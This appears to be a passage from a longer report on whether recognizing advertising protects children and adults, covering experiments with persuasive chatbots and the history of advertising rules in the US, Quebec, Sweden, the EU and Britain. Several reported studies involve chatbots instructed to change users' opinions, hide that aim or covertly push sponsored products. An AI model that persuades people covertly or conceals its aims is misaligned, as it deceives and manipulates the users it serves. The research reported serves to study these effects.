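Comparisons across studies are somewhat unreliable because the products, children and measures differ. In *The Effects of Food Marketing on Children's Preferences*, Chernin (2008) tested a single group of 133 children aged five to eleven, the years in which most children come to understand that advertisements are meant to sell. Food commercials made the children like the advertised products more, and the effect was as large for the older children as for the younger ones. With so few children, the study could have missed a moderate age difference, so the result doesn't rule one out. But Nairn lists seven publications that point the same way, including Chernin's and Livingstone and Helsper's.

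Nairn argues that teenagers may be more vulnerable to advertising than ten-year-olds. She says puberty makes people more responsive to rewards years before the brain systems that restrain impulses have matured. She infers the greater vulnerability from brain development, without a direct test of advertisements, and calls for the missing research.

### Having the knowledge and using it

Esther Rozendaal and colleagues (2011) gave an influential explanation of why understanding protects children so little. A child has to recall what she knows about advertising and act on it while she is watching or playing, and advertisers try to keep her absorbed. The girl with the phone game might be able to explain in-game purchases to her teacher and still tap the button because the fox is sad and the castle is right there. Interviews about what commercials are for miss this problem because the questions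 prompt her to recall what she knows. Rozendaal and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to also study children's general attitudes to advertising, since habitual distrust takes less effort to apply than reasoning about somebody's motives.

Nairn draws on dual-process theories to argue that some influence works automatically, without engaging what people know about persuasion. A child who sees the film character Shrek on a yogurt pot comes to associate the yogurt with the pleasure of the film and of a trip to the cinema, whether or not she is sceptical of advertising. Nairn cites an experiment by Gibson (2008), which paired the logos of Coke and Pepsi with pleasant or unpleasant pictures and words. The pairings changed the automatic associations of adults who had no strong preference between the two brands. The effect of such associations on what people buy is less certain. If they do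 affect it, a child could pass every test of advertising literacy and still be just as easily influenced by the character on the pot.

One obvious remedy is to remind children that they are watching advertising. Anna Coates and colleagues (2019) tested this with 151 children aged nine to eleven. Some watched a YouTube star promote an unhealthy snack, with or without a notice that the video contained advertising, and others watched a promotion for something that wasn't food. The researchers then let the children eat. Those who had seen the notice ate 41% more of the promoted snack than those who had watched the non-food promotion. The notice clearly didn't protect them, though groups of about fifty are too small to establish that such notices make children eat more.

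Adults also fail to use what they know when they have other things on their minds. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani (2000) studied how customers and bystanders judge a salesperson who flatters the customer. The customers were busier because they had to keep up their side of the conversation. When the salesperson's motive was obvious, both groups saw through the flattery. When it was less obvious, the customers found the salesperson more sincere than the bystanders did. So mental load mattered most when people had to think about the tactic to notice it.

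Mood and purpose matter too, even when people think equally hard. In *Vigilant Against Manipulation*, Kirmani and Zhu (2007) showed 129 students an advertisement for an invented digital camera, citing a study in which consumers rated its pictures above its rivals'. When the magazine *Consumer Reports* had supposedly run the study and the advertisement named the rivals, students rated the brand 4.32 out of 7. The rating was 3.05 when the camera's maker had supposedly run the study and the advertisement compared the camera only with "the leading brand".

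The intermediate case, with an independent study but an unnamed rival, was the revealing one. Students who had just written about their hopes and ambitions rated the brand 4.41, while those who had written about their duties and obligations rated it 3.23. Both groups presumably knew the same things about advertising, but a few minutes of thinking about duties had made one group more watchful. This complicates a rule based on what people could have recognized, because both what they could recognize and what they bring to mind may depend on something as minor as a short writing task.

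Trust can also make people less resistant to an advertisement even when they recognize it as one. Pergelova and Hachey (2023), in *#Sponsored*, used focus groups and a survey to study why followers who recognize an influencer's paid post often don't resist it. They point to trust in the influencer, overconfidence in one's own ability to cope with advertising, and the impression that the influencer is being open. If openness earns trust, a frank disclosure may partly weaken the resistance it creates. Many disclosures fail even to make people recognize the advertising. Pergelova and Hachey cite work on sponsored articles in which only 2% to 11% of readers recognized the advertising, and other work in which the words "paid ad" did better than "sponsored".

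### How a warning could work

Psychologists use the term "forewarning" for learning in advance that someone will try to persuade you, or what that person will argue. According to *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, forewarning encourages people to argue back in their heads, and it works better when it comes some time before the message, because they have time to prepare. People argue less with stories, because the intention behind a story is less clear. The fox's plea is a story, and it gives a player no claim to dispute, except perhaps that the fox's friends are stuck.

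Meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, generally support the idea that recognizing persuasion helps people resist it. Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn's two meta-analyses of forewarning (2003) are the usual evidence that warnings produce resistance. For sponsored content, a meta-analysis by Martin Eisend and colleagues (2020) found that disclosure makes people more likely to recognize advertising and lowers their opinion of the brand. These averages hide a lot of variation, though, because they combine warnings that carry very different information.

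A warning may also provoke reactance, the urge to regain a freedom that seems threatened. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) gave 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain a description of a campaign's outreach on issues they cared about. The campaign aimed either to inform or to persuade, using either a human or a chatbot. In both countries, people found openly persuasive outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy, and they judged outreach by a chatbot more harshly than outreach by a human. But the experiment measured people's opinions of the campaign, not whether it could change their minds, and people can resent a campaign and still be persuaded by it.

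The best evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign who receives a warning. Without random assignment, it is hard to separate the effect of awareness from other differences between people who are aware and people who are not. For example, in a dissertation on targeted political advertising, Jansen found that users who knew about the targeting resisted the message more, but people who notice targeting may be harder to persuade anyway.

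### Learning that the speaker is a machine

A label saying that a speaker is an AI identifies the source but not its purpose, and such labels have had almost no effect on persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message that OpenAI's GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, some were told that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by almost ten points out of a hundred on average, and the label made no reliable difference.

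Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, got the same result in live conversation. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of sixty policies. One group first saw a card with the European Commission's badge for AI-generated content, and a banner stayed on the screen throughout the chat. Almost everyone in that group remembered the label, but it changed neither how much the chatbot persuaded them nor how manipulative they thought the chatbot was.

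Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label told people nothing new, because 98% or 99% of people in every group, labeled or not, knew they were talking to a chatbot. That is convincing for chatbots, but it can't be the whole explanation. Only 31% of the readers to whom Gallegos and colleagues gave no label thought an AI had written the message, so in that study the label did tell most people something new. More likely, learning that a machine wrote an argument gives most people no particular reason to doubt it. The label may also have made the message more credible by calling its author an "expert AI model."

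### Learning what the machine wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave another group the same badge and card, but added a statement to the card that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. They also named the position it would argue for and quoted the instructions, including the order not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds. This group's opinions moved only half as far as the others'. Its members also reported arguing back more in their heads and were more willing to punish the campaign behind the chatbot. They weren't noticeably angrier, which suggests that the disclosure worked more by prompting counterarguments than by provoking resentment.

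The addition revealed the chatbot's aim, its method and the fact that somebody had told it to hide its aim, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that much less information may be enough. They told some of their 3,208 American participants only that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present one side of an issue. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that argued one side of a political question, either denser housing or one of fifteen others. The general warning also cut the change in opinion by roughly half. Adding which side the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference.

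The warning cut the change in participants' answers by about half, but the reduction was small in absolute terms. It was 1.8 points out of a hundred in Orchinik and Rand's housing experiment and a little over three in their other one, compared with nearly seven in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's. The percentage is also approximate because Orchinik and Rand's chatbot usually argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has talked to them. This probably explains some of the change in the unwarned group, in which case the warning removed more than half of the actual persuasion.

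### When people know and are persuaded anyway

In other experiments, telling people what was going on protected them much less. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, randomly designated a fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep. In an ordinary search engine that ranked the sponsored books higher, 22.4% of participants chose one. When a chatbot had instructions to push those books, well over half did. Another group used the same chatbot but was told that it would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label on each of them. More than half of this group still chose a sponsored book. Their scores for identifying which books the chatbot had favoured averaged only 35%, although the labels had been on the screen the whole time.

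Salvi and colleagues then revealed everything, including which books were sponsored, and let people exchange their book for a dollar. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in each group that had used the pushy chatbot, and the labels didn't affect the size of the drop. Most people who had wanted to keep their book still did after learning how they had come to choose it, perhaps because they liked it.

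In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested a warning about personality-targeted advertising. They showed British participants real political advertisements from Facebook, some of which matched the participant's personality. On half of the matching advertisements, a pop-up explained that the style seemed tailored to appeal to the viewer. Across three studies with a total of 1,767 participants, people rated the matching advertisements as more persuasive than the others, with or without the pop-up.

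The researchers call the pop-up's effect practically equivalent to zero, but their threshold for that was generous, at more than half the size of the advantage that matching gave. The pop-up removed about 12%, 22% and 37% of that advantage in the three studies, and only the last reduction was statistically distinguishable from zero. This makes the pop-up a weak defence, though perhaps not a useless one. The ratings also came from the participants themselves, who may have read the pop-up as a compliment on how well the advertisement suited them.

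*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an AI suggested ways to finish their sentences. The suggestions favored one side, and the writers' own views moved in the same direction. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, made no difference. In PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Williams-Ceci described the team as "very surprised" by this.

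| What people learned | Experiment | What the AI or advertiser influenced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote this | Gallegos and colleagues | Support for a policy | 0.1 points' difference from no label, within the margin of error |
| You are talking to an AI | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Support for a policy | Shift of 13.1 points, against 12.6 with no label |
| This AI has instructions to change your mind, and here they are | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Support for a policy | Shift of 6.3 points, against 12.6 |
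| People can prompt AIs to persuade (with or without this one's position) | Orchinik and Rand | Political attitudes | 48% less change |
| The chatbot promotes some books, and these are the ones | Salvi and colleagues | Choice of a book | 55.5% chose a sponsored book, against 61.2%; not a reliable difference |
| This advertisement seems tailored to you | Carrella and colleagues | Rated persuasiveness, out of 5 | 0.03 to 0.06 points lower |
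| The writing assistant is biased | Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Views on public issues | No reduction |

Naming the source did nothing in these experiments, and naming the aim worked in two of about four settings, depending on how one counts the pop-ups and the writing assistant. Both successes involved political arguments in conversation. Someone who learns that a chatbot wants her to support denser housing can ask what it has left out. She has less to say against the suggestion that she would enjoy a certain thriller, and she came to the chatbot for a suggestion. The writing assistant's words end up in her own essay, and people don't usually look for flaws in what they are saying themselves. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments weren't designed to test it and differ in many other ways. Salvi and colleagues' result is also too imprecise to rule out a reduction of about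 twelve percentage points, which would still have left sponsored books more than twice as popular as in the search engine.

If the explanation is right, knowing that the studio wants $4.99 may protect the father less than knowing a campaign's aims protects a voter. The fox's appeal contains no argument to rebut, and the player has come to enjoy the fox's company.

### Warnings can also keep out the truth

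All these experiments count less persuasion as success. That makes sense if the persuader is misleading people, but a warned listener may resist a sound argument just as strongly. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who each held a view that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT had instructions to talk them out of it and to stay truthful. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing political side. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party.

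Without the message, people moved 1.20 points toward the expert view on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest version, they moved 0.86 points, or 28% less. The share who completely gave up the misconception fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. The transcripts show that people who saw the strongest version wrote and argued more than the others, yet they ended up further from the expert view.

The message in this experiment attacked the chatbot's fairness instead of disclosing its aim, so the experiment didn't directly test intent labels. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot also had instructions to rely on facts and evidence. Some of the persuasion that their disclosure prevented, and some of the 6.3 points that remained, may have been a reasonable response to good evidence. An opinion scale can't distinguish such a response from being misled. To show that recognition protects people, an experiment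 would have to compare honest and misleading persuaders and find that the warning worked mainly against the misleading ones.

### Could training or better timing close the gap?

Supporters of advertising literacy can reply that a few lines of text are a weak test of what people could learn. Proper training might make suspicion habitual, and a well-timed reminder might bring it to mind when people need it. The most established training method is inoculation, which exposes people to weakened examples of misleading arguments so that they will recognize real ones. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains in which the protection extended to arguments that the training hadn't covered. It also describes a field experiment that showed 90-second videos about manipulation techniques to about 5.4 million YouTube users. But that experiment tested whether viewers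 could identify the techniques, and the evidence on children suggests that identifying a technique may not be enough to resist it.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a tutorial helps people resist persuasion by a chatbot. The tutorial is a game in which players take the role of a language model in training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and learn to choose the replies that earn a reward, while seeing how a model can use emotion and personal details to persuade. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. All 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money from them for no stated cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

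The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42% lower after the game, though the study had so few participants that the true reduction could be anywhere from 4% to 65%. Success rates fell in all three situations, including the one with the charity, so the training seems to have made people harder to persuade in general. Fan and colleagues see signs of better judgment in how much people gave. Among those who paid anything, trained participants gave more to the charity than untrained ones ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). This is encouraging, but the averages cover only people the chatbot persuaded, and the training changed who those people were, so the differences may not reflect better judgment.

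The evidence on when to warn people is mixed. Research on forewarning favours warning people early enough that they have time to prepare. But Campbell, Mohr and Verlegh (2013) studied brands placed in television programmes and found that viewers corrected their opinion of the brand more when the disclosure came after the programme. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure came immediately before the conversation and stayed visible during it, and it worked well. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tried warnings both before and after, and neither worked. Timing may improve a warning that already works, but it doesn't seem to make a warning effective when people have no way to argue with the influence.

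Children would gain least from these warnings. The disclosure that worked best for adults was a page of text, which a five-year-old can't read, and it relied on readers being able to think of what the other side might say. All these experiments also tested warnings that were new to the adults who saw them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect may weaken as people get used to such warnings, as they have to cookie notices and the small print on medicines.

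A more persuasive chatbot could also offset the protection a warning gives, even if the warning still works. If a warning halves a chatbot's effect, a chatbot twice as persuasive will move a warned person as far as the present one moves an unwarned person. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure prevented slightly more persuasion on issues where they expected people to be easier to move (7.6 points) than on the rest (6.2 points). But both figures come from the same chatbot with the same instructions to use facts and avoid emotional appeals, so they don't show how well disclosure would work against a stronger persuader.

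## How have regulators turned children's understanding of advertising into rules?

In 1978 the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), proposed banning all television advertising to children too young to know what advertising is. Three years later its staff still believed the theory behind the ban but couldn't write a workable rule, so the agency dropped the proposal. Quebec then used the staff's evidence to defend its own ban in Canada's highest court. Regulators elsewhere have mostly chosen narrower rules, which forbid certain kinds of appeal, require labels or restrict advertising for harmful products. These rules are also the most likely to apply to a phone game like the fox's.

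### The theory that every advertisement deceives a small child

The FTC can act against deceptive or unfair advertising, and it judges whether an ad aimed at children is deceptive by how an ordinary child would understand it. *Advertising to Kids and the FTC*, a 2004 article by Beales, then head of the agency's consumer protection bureau, describes several such cases. One commercial showed a toy horse standing up by itself, though the real toy fell over. Another showed toy helicopters hovering with the help of thin wires and unseen hands. Adults might suspect a trick, but children expect the toy to do at home what it did on screen.

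In those cases, the commercial gave children a false idea of the toy. The 1978 proposal went further, on the theory that any commercial misleads a small child about what a commercial is. Westen (2006), who ran the proceeding, explains the legal reasoning in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children*. The FTC already treated the omission of an important fact as deception. For example, it had stopped actors in white coats from selling products because viewers would take them for doctors. It also objected to subliminal advertising, which supposedly flashed by too fast to notice, because it would get past people's defences. (Westen adds that the subliminal messages later turned out to be a hoax.) The staff reasoned that a child who doesn't know she is watching an advertisement has no defences either. One psychologist told them that a very young child takes Tony the Tiger, the cartoon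 on the Frosted Flakes box, for a friend who loves her and wants her to grow up big and strong.

This norm was listener-relative. The cereal company hid nothing, and whether its commercial was deceptive depended entirely on who was watching.

The proposal had three main parts. The first would have banned all television advertising to audiences with a significant proportion of children too young to understand its selling purpose, which the staff initially took to mean under eight. The second would have banned advertising the sugary foods worst for teeth to audiences with many children aged eight to eleven. The third would have made advertisers of other sugary foods pay for nutritional or health messages to the same age group. Only the first part depended on whether children could recognize advertising's purpose. Westen says the older children knew they were watching advertisements, but couldn't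 weigh a sweet now against tooth decay years later.

### The opposition and the 1980 Act

In March 1978, before the FTC had formally proposed the plan, an editorial in the usually friendly *Washington Post* called it "a preposterous intervention that would turn the FTC into a great national nanny". Industry then raised $16 million to fight the proposal, which Westen puts at a quarter of the agency's budget. The opponents included cereal, sugar, sweet and toy companies, broadcasters, and farmers who grew wheat for sugared cereals. Tobacco companies joined because they expected to be next. A federal judge disqualified the FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, for bias after he gave a speech about children's advertising. An appeals court reversed the decision, but Pertschuk withdrew from the proceeding anyway.

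In 1980 Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, and the agency briefly shut down. Congress also passed the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act, which barred the agency from basing any rule in this proceeding, or a substantially similar one, on the unfairness of the advertising. The Act still allowed a rule based on deception, the staff's main theory, so they could in principle have continued. But Ronald Reagan was elected president that November, and by March 1981 the proposal no longer had enough votes.

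Westen thinks the staff made a tactical mistake by putting every remedy into one proceeding, which united all their possible opponents. Beales thinks that lobbying alone can't explain such a strong reaction from Congress and that the proposal was widely seen as a gross overreach. The *Post* editorial supports Beales on this point because it appeared before most of the campaign against the proposal.

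### Why the staff couldn't write the rule

The FTC staff's final report of March 1981 kept the psychological finding but lowered the age, concluding that children six and under can't understand or evaluate the persuasive message of advertising. The staff rejected disclosures as a remedy, because children who don't understand advertising won't understand a notice about it either. The remaining option was a ban, but the staff couldn't find a way to limit one to advertising directed at small children.

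Regulators first tried to define the advertising ban by each programme's audience. A ban limited to programmes where children aged two to six made up at least half of the audience would have covered only one network programme, the highly praised children's show *Captain Kangaroo*. Lowering the threshold to 30% would have added no others. At 20%, the ban would have covered 24 programmes, most of them on weekend mornings, but small children did only 13% of their viewing at those times, so they would still have seen most of the advertising they saw before. Up to four fifths of the audience for the newly covered programmes would have been older people, to whom the theory behind the ban didn't apply.

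The staff also considered basing the ban on the content of the programme or advertisement. This failed because younger and older children liked the same things. Westen recalls that the most popular programme among young children was the sitcom *I Love Lucy*. A rule based on their favourites would have removed the commercials from *Lucy* and left them in the Saturday cartoons. Broadcasters also argued that advertising paid for children's programmes, so the ban would punish whoever was best at attracting small children. Westen privately thought the broadcasting regulator could require programmes without advertising, but the FTC had no power to promise that.

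Beales thinks the proposal was a mistake and Westen still regrets its failure, yet they give nearly the same account of the audience problem, which is some evidence that the account is right. They differ on how much the problem mattered, and Westen says the proceeding ended mainly because of politics. The problem arose because broadcasting sends everyone the same commercial. A phone game can show one scene to the girl and another to her aunt if the studio knows which of them is playing.

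The two sugar rules ran into different problems. Tooth decay depends on how much sugar a food contains, how often people eat it and how well it sticks to their teeth, so a ban based on the risk of decay might have stopped advertisements for raisins and allowed them for fizzy drinks. Westen says potato crisps turned out to be among the worst foods. The staff couldn't find a scientific method, accepted by enough dentists, for ranking foods. Before making companies pay for counter-messages, the staff also needed to show that soft drink advertising changed children's long-term attitudes to nutrition, and they couldn't.

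### Quebec wins with the same evidence

Quebec's Consumer Protection Act forbids commercial advertising directed at anyone under thirteen. A toy company challenged the ban, and the province's Court of Appeal held that it unjustifiably limited free expression. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban by three votes to two in *Irwin Toy Ltd. v. Québec (Procureur général)* (1989).

*A Methodology of Expressive Freedom*, a chapter of teaching materials on Canadian constitutional law, reprints the main passages of the judgment. All five judges agreed that advertising to children is expression, so Quebec had to justify limiting it and relied heavily on the FTC staff's 1981 report. The majority read the report as showing that children aged two to six can't tell programmes from advertising and believe whatever advertisements tell them. They called it a sound basis for concluding that "television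 advertising directed at young children is per se manipulative".

The words "per se" are odd here, because the judges' reasoning depends entirely on the audience. They stressed that companies could still advertise children's products to parents, and described the ban as "simply a prohibition against directing advertisements to those unaware of their persuasive intent". By this reasoning, an honest commercial for a good toy would be manipulative if aimed at a four-year-old but not if aimed at her mother. The judges also overstated the evidence, since experiments from the same period found that most five-year-olds could spot a commercial. It is much better established that small children don't understand why the commercial is there.

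The FTC evidence covered children up to six, so the majority had to defend the limit of thirteen. They conceded that opinion was more divided about older children. The studies suggested that at some point between seven and adolescence, children come to understand advertising as well as adults do. But the majority thought the legislature could protect more than "the most clearly vulnerable group", as long as it drew the line reasonably. Evidence that a clear majority of the group needed protection would help show that the line was reasonable.

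Whether eleven- and twelve-year-olds pass that test depends on which kind of intent they have to understand. Nearly all the oldest children in the Perth study understood selling intent, but most didn't understand persuasive intent. The judges spoke of persuasive intent, so these later results support the line they drew, though not by a wide margin.

The judgment is weaker where it assumes that understanding advertising protects children from it. The majority said that advertisers exploit children's inability to "acknowledge and thereby resist or treat with some scepticism" the persuasive intent of an advertisement. Research since then gives little reason to believe that recognizing this intent helps children resist it, since food commercials seem to affect older children about as much as younger ones. This doesn't undermine the case for protecting small children, but it makes it harder to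 explain why protection should stop once children understand the intent.

Quebec also addressed the targeting problem, which the FTC staff had tried to solve by sorting programmes by audience and removing all advertising from some of them. Quebec judges each advertisement by its product, its presentation, and when and where it appears. The regulator's guidelines distinguish products made only for children, such as toys, from those that strongly attract children, such as certain cereals, and from those for adults. They also consider how far the advertisement is designed to appeal to children, and whether children make up less than 5%, 5% to 15%, or over 15% of the audience. A car advertisement can therefore run during a cartoon when a toy advertisement cannot. A committee checks commercials in advance.

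Quebec's higher age limit probably made this easier, though the judges didn't defend the limit on that ground. The FTC staff couldn't separate advertisements that appeal to five-year-olds from those that appeal to ten-year-olds, but Quebec doesn't have to because it protects both ages.

Justice McIntyre, joined by Justice Beetz, would have struck down Quebec's ban on advertising to children even with proof that such advertising had harmed some of them. He found it ironic that governments usually justify restricting expression as a benefit to the people they are keeping it from. He wrote that the early church had restricted access to the scriptures this way, and that others had used similar arguments against educating women. He accepted that Quebec's ban was a much smaller matter, but he saw it as "a small abandonment of a principle of vital importance". His examples concern adults wrongly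 treated as incapable of judgment. The comparison fits a four-year-old poorly, because her incapacity is real and temporary, though it fits a bright twelve-year-old better.

### Free speech and self-regulation in the United States

American courts are closer to McIntyre's view. As Beales explains, in 1980, while the FTC proceeding was still open, the US Supreme Court set out a test for restrictions on truthful advertising of lawful products. The government must have a substantial interest, the restriction must directly advance that interest, and no more limited restriction could serve it as well. In 2001 the Court applied this test to a Massachusetts ban on outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. It accepted that preventing children from smoking was a compelling aim and that the ban served it, but struck down the ban because it kept too much lawful information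 from adults.

A revived version of the 1978 ban would face the same objection, since up to 80% of the affected viewers would be older than the children it was meant to protect. Its supporters could reply that the Constitution doesn't protect misleading advertising, and that all advertising misleads a child who can't recognize it. That reply works for a message that only small children receive, but it doesn't settle whether the ban could cover a broadcast that also reaches older viewers who aren't misled.

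Beales favours self-regulation partly because private codes don't have to satisfy the First Amendment. The American industry's Children's Advertising Review Unit has guidelines that tell companies not to exploit the credulity of children under 12, and by his count it handled over 100 cases and inquiries a year. He also points to the alcohol industry's code, which told companies to avoid media where at least half the audience was under 21. Only half of the companies complied in 1999, but compliance reached 99% by 2003 after pressure from the FTC. This shows that companies will follow a code when a regulator is watching, but a threshold of half the audience was also easy to meet. Beales himself notes that percentage standards miss many of the media most popular with young people. Irwin Toy had pointed to a Canadian broadcasters' code as a milder alternative to Quebec's ban. The majority answered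 that a legislature that reasonably considers advertising to children manipulative may ban it instead.

### Sweden's limit and the problem of borders

Sweden has banned television advertising aimed at children under twelve since 1991, when it got its first commercial terrestrial channel. Bjurström's report for the Swedish Consumer Agency, usually cited as the basis for the limit, appeared three years later, so it could only support a limit that already existed. He reviewed the research and concluded that some children can tell commercials from programmes at three or four, and practically all can by ten. He thought one could not count on most children having a fuller understanding of what advertising is for until around twelve.

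Sweden and the FTC staff responded in opposite ways to uncertainty about when children understand advertising. The staff chose an age below which hardly any child understands it, so that few children would receive protection they didn't need. Sweden chose an age by which it expected most children to understand advertising well, and accepted that many ten-year-olds would get more protection than they needed.

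The ban had a large gap from the start, because some channels with Swedish audiences broadcast from Britain. In 1997 the European Court of Justice considered commercials that the publisher De Agostini had run on one of these channels for a children's magazine about dinosaurs. The court held that Sweden couldn't apply its ban to broadcasts from other member states, though it could still act against misleading advertising. The ban also covers only television, so it wouldn't affect the fox.

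### Forbidding one kind of appeal

The European Union has a narrower rule that covers all media. Since 2005, its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has listed practices that are always unfair, including a "direct exhortation" to children to buy an advertised product or to persuade their parents to buy it for them. Nobody has to show that a particular child misunderstood anything. The rule reflects a general judgment about children, but whether an ad breaks it depends mostly on what the advertiser said.

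The rule therefore depends on what counts as direct. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied it to an advertisement for *Runes of Magic*, an online fantasy game. The advertisement urged players to "pimp" their characters and grab a bargain, and linked to the items for sale. The court thought the informal form of address and youthful slang showed that the advertisement was aimed at children. In March 2025 European consumer authorities took action against the Swedish company behind *Star Stable*, a horse-riding game popular with girls, partly over appeals to children to buy in-game currency.

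The rule is harder to apply to the fox, because he never mentions buying anything. A court might find that the plea and the button together amount to an exhortation. But a studio can write a sad scene without an imperative, and the scene may be more persuasive that way. The rule covers the crudest appeals, which are also the ones children are most likely to recognize.

### Rules based on harm

Regulators can also ignore whether people recognize advertising and ask what it does to them. The FTC had more success with this approach when the harm was specific. According to Beales, it objected to a rice commercial that showed a young child cooking without an adult, and to a doll commercial in which a little girl used an electric hairdryer beside a basin of water. A child who understood that the commercial was selling a doll could still have copied the girl.

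In the early 1990s the FTC challenged television commercials in which characters such as Santa Claus and Popeye invited children to phone them. The calls typically cost $2 for the first minute and 45 cents for each additional one, charged to the parents' bill. The FTC called this unfair because parents could not decline or control the charges. Its later rule on pay-per-call numbers bans advertising them to children under twelve and requires advertisements aimed at twelve- to seventeen-year-olds to say that callers need a parent's permission. In January 2025 the FTC took similar action against the maker of the game *Genshin Impact*, which agreed to pay $20 million and to stop selling randomized prizes to under-16s without a parent's consent.

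Britain has gone furthest with harm-based rules for food. Since January 2026 it has banned companies from advertising "less healthy" food and drink on television between 5.30 am and 9 pm, and from paying to advertise it online at any time. A product is covered if it is in one of thirteen categories, such as sweets, crisps and sugary cereals, and scores too high on a nutritional scale that adds points for energy, saturated fat, sugar and salt and subtracts points for fruit, fibre and protein. The FTC staff couldn't find this kind of measure for tooth decay. Legislators can accept some odd classifications when experts broadly accept the scoring method.

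A harm-based rule fits some of the psychological evidence better. If food commercials work on eleven-year-olds as well as on five-year-olds, a rule that protects both makes more sense than one that stops protecting children once they understand selling intent. But a harm-based rule also restricts what companies can tell adults, so it has to prevent enough harm to justify the restriction. The British government estimated that its restrictions would remove up to 7.2 billion calories a year from children's diets. For the country's roughly 14 million children, that averages less than two calories a day each, though the benefit may be concentrated among those who eat the most of these foods. The rules also exempt brand advertisements that don't identify a less healthy product, so a company can still associate its name and mascot with fun, which is a large part of how advertising influences children.

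Beales has another objection to rules based on health. The share of American children aged six to seventeen without cavities in their permanent teeth rose from 26% to 55% in the two decades after 1978, although the FTC never restricted sugar advertising. He credits better dental care and fluoride in the water. This shows that other measures can do more than an advertising ban, but not that the advertising had no effect.

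| Rule | What it restricts | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| FTC proposal of 1978, first part | All television advertising to the youngest children | They don't know it is advertising |
| Quebec | Commercial advertising directed at under-13s | They don't grasp its persuasive intent |
| Sweden | Television advertising aimed at under-12s | They don't fully understand its purpose |
| EU directive | Directly urging children to buy or to ask their parents | It takes advantage of children, whatever a particular child understands |
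| FTC rule on pay-per-call numbers | Advertising them to under-12s; a notice for ages 12 to 17 | Parents get a bill they can't control |
| UK food rules | Advertising less healthy food before 9 p.m. or, if paid for, online | The products contribute to obesity |

### Labels for children

Labels restrict speech less than bans do, so courts and companies tend to prefer them. The FTC staff's 1981 objection still holds for small children. Labels make more sense for children of about eight to twelve, many of whom understand what advertising is for but fail to notice it on a web page or in a video. A label could identify it for them.

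In 2023 the FTC's staff returned to the subject in *Protecting Kids from Stealth Advertising in Digital Media*, a paper about advertising that blends into games, videos and influencers' posts. The paper first recommends that companies clearly separate advertising from children's entertainment. It also recommends spoken and written notices when the advertising appears, an easily recognizable icon, and more education for children and parents. None of these recommendations is binding. Putting separation first is sensible, since it helps children notice advertising without having to read anything. But children who notice the advertising may still want the product, as the experiment with the YouTube star's snack suggests.

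### The Digital Fairness Act

The largest recent change is still a proposal. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, published on 11 November 2026, would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would keep the directive's list of forbidden practices and add rules for the digital economy. CADE Project's *Commission presents 2030 Consumer Agenda* describes how the plan began as a general reform of consumer law and came to focus more on minors as "vulnerable consumers".

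The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) summarizes the draft law. Some of its rules would protect everyone, such as a ban on online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Influencers would have to label each paid message "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", and they couldn't directly urge minors to buy things or to pester their parents. Traders couldn't use profiling to target advertising at anyone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor, a rule that already applies to online platforms. Games directed at minors, or known to attract them, would have to switch off virtual currencies for minors until a parent approves. In some cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply a year after entering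 into force.

The draft combines approaches regulators have tried separately. Labels depend on the player recognizing advertising, the ban on urging children to buy restricts the persuader's method, and the currency rule puts a parent in charge. The rules for minors use age alone, so a seventeen-year-old who designs games gets the same protection as a five-year-old. An age cutoff is cruder than the psychology, but much easier to apply than a test of what each player understands.

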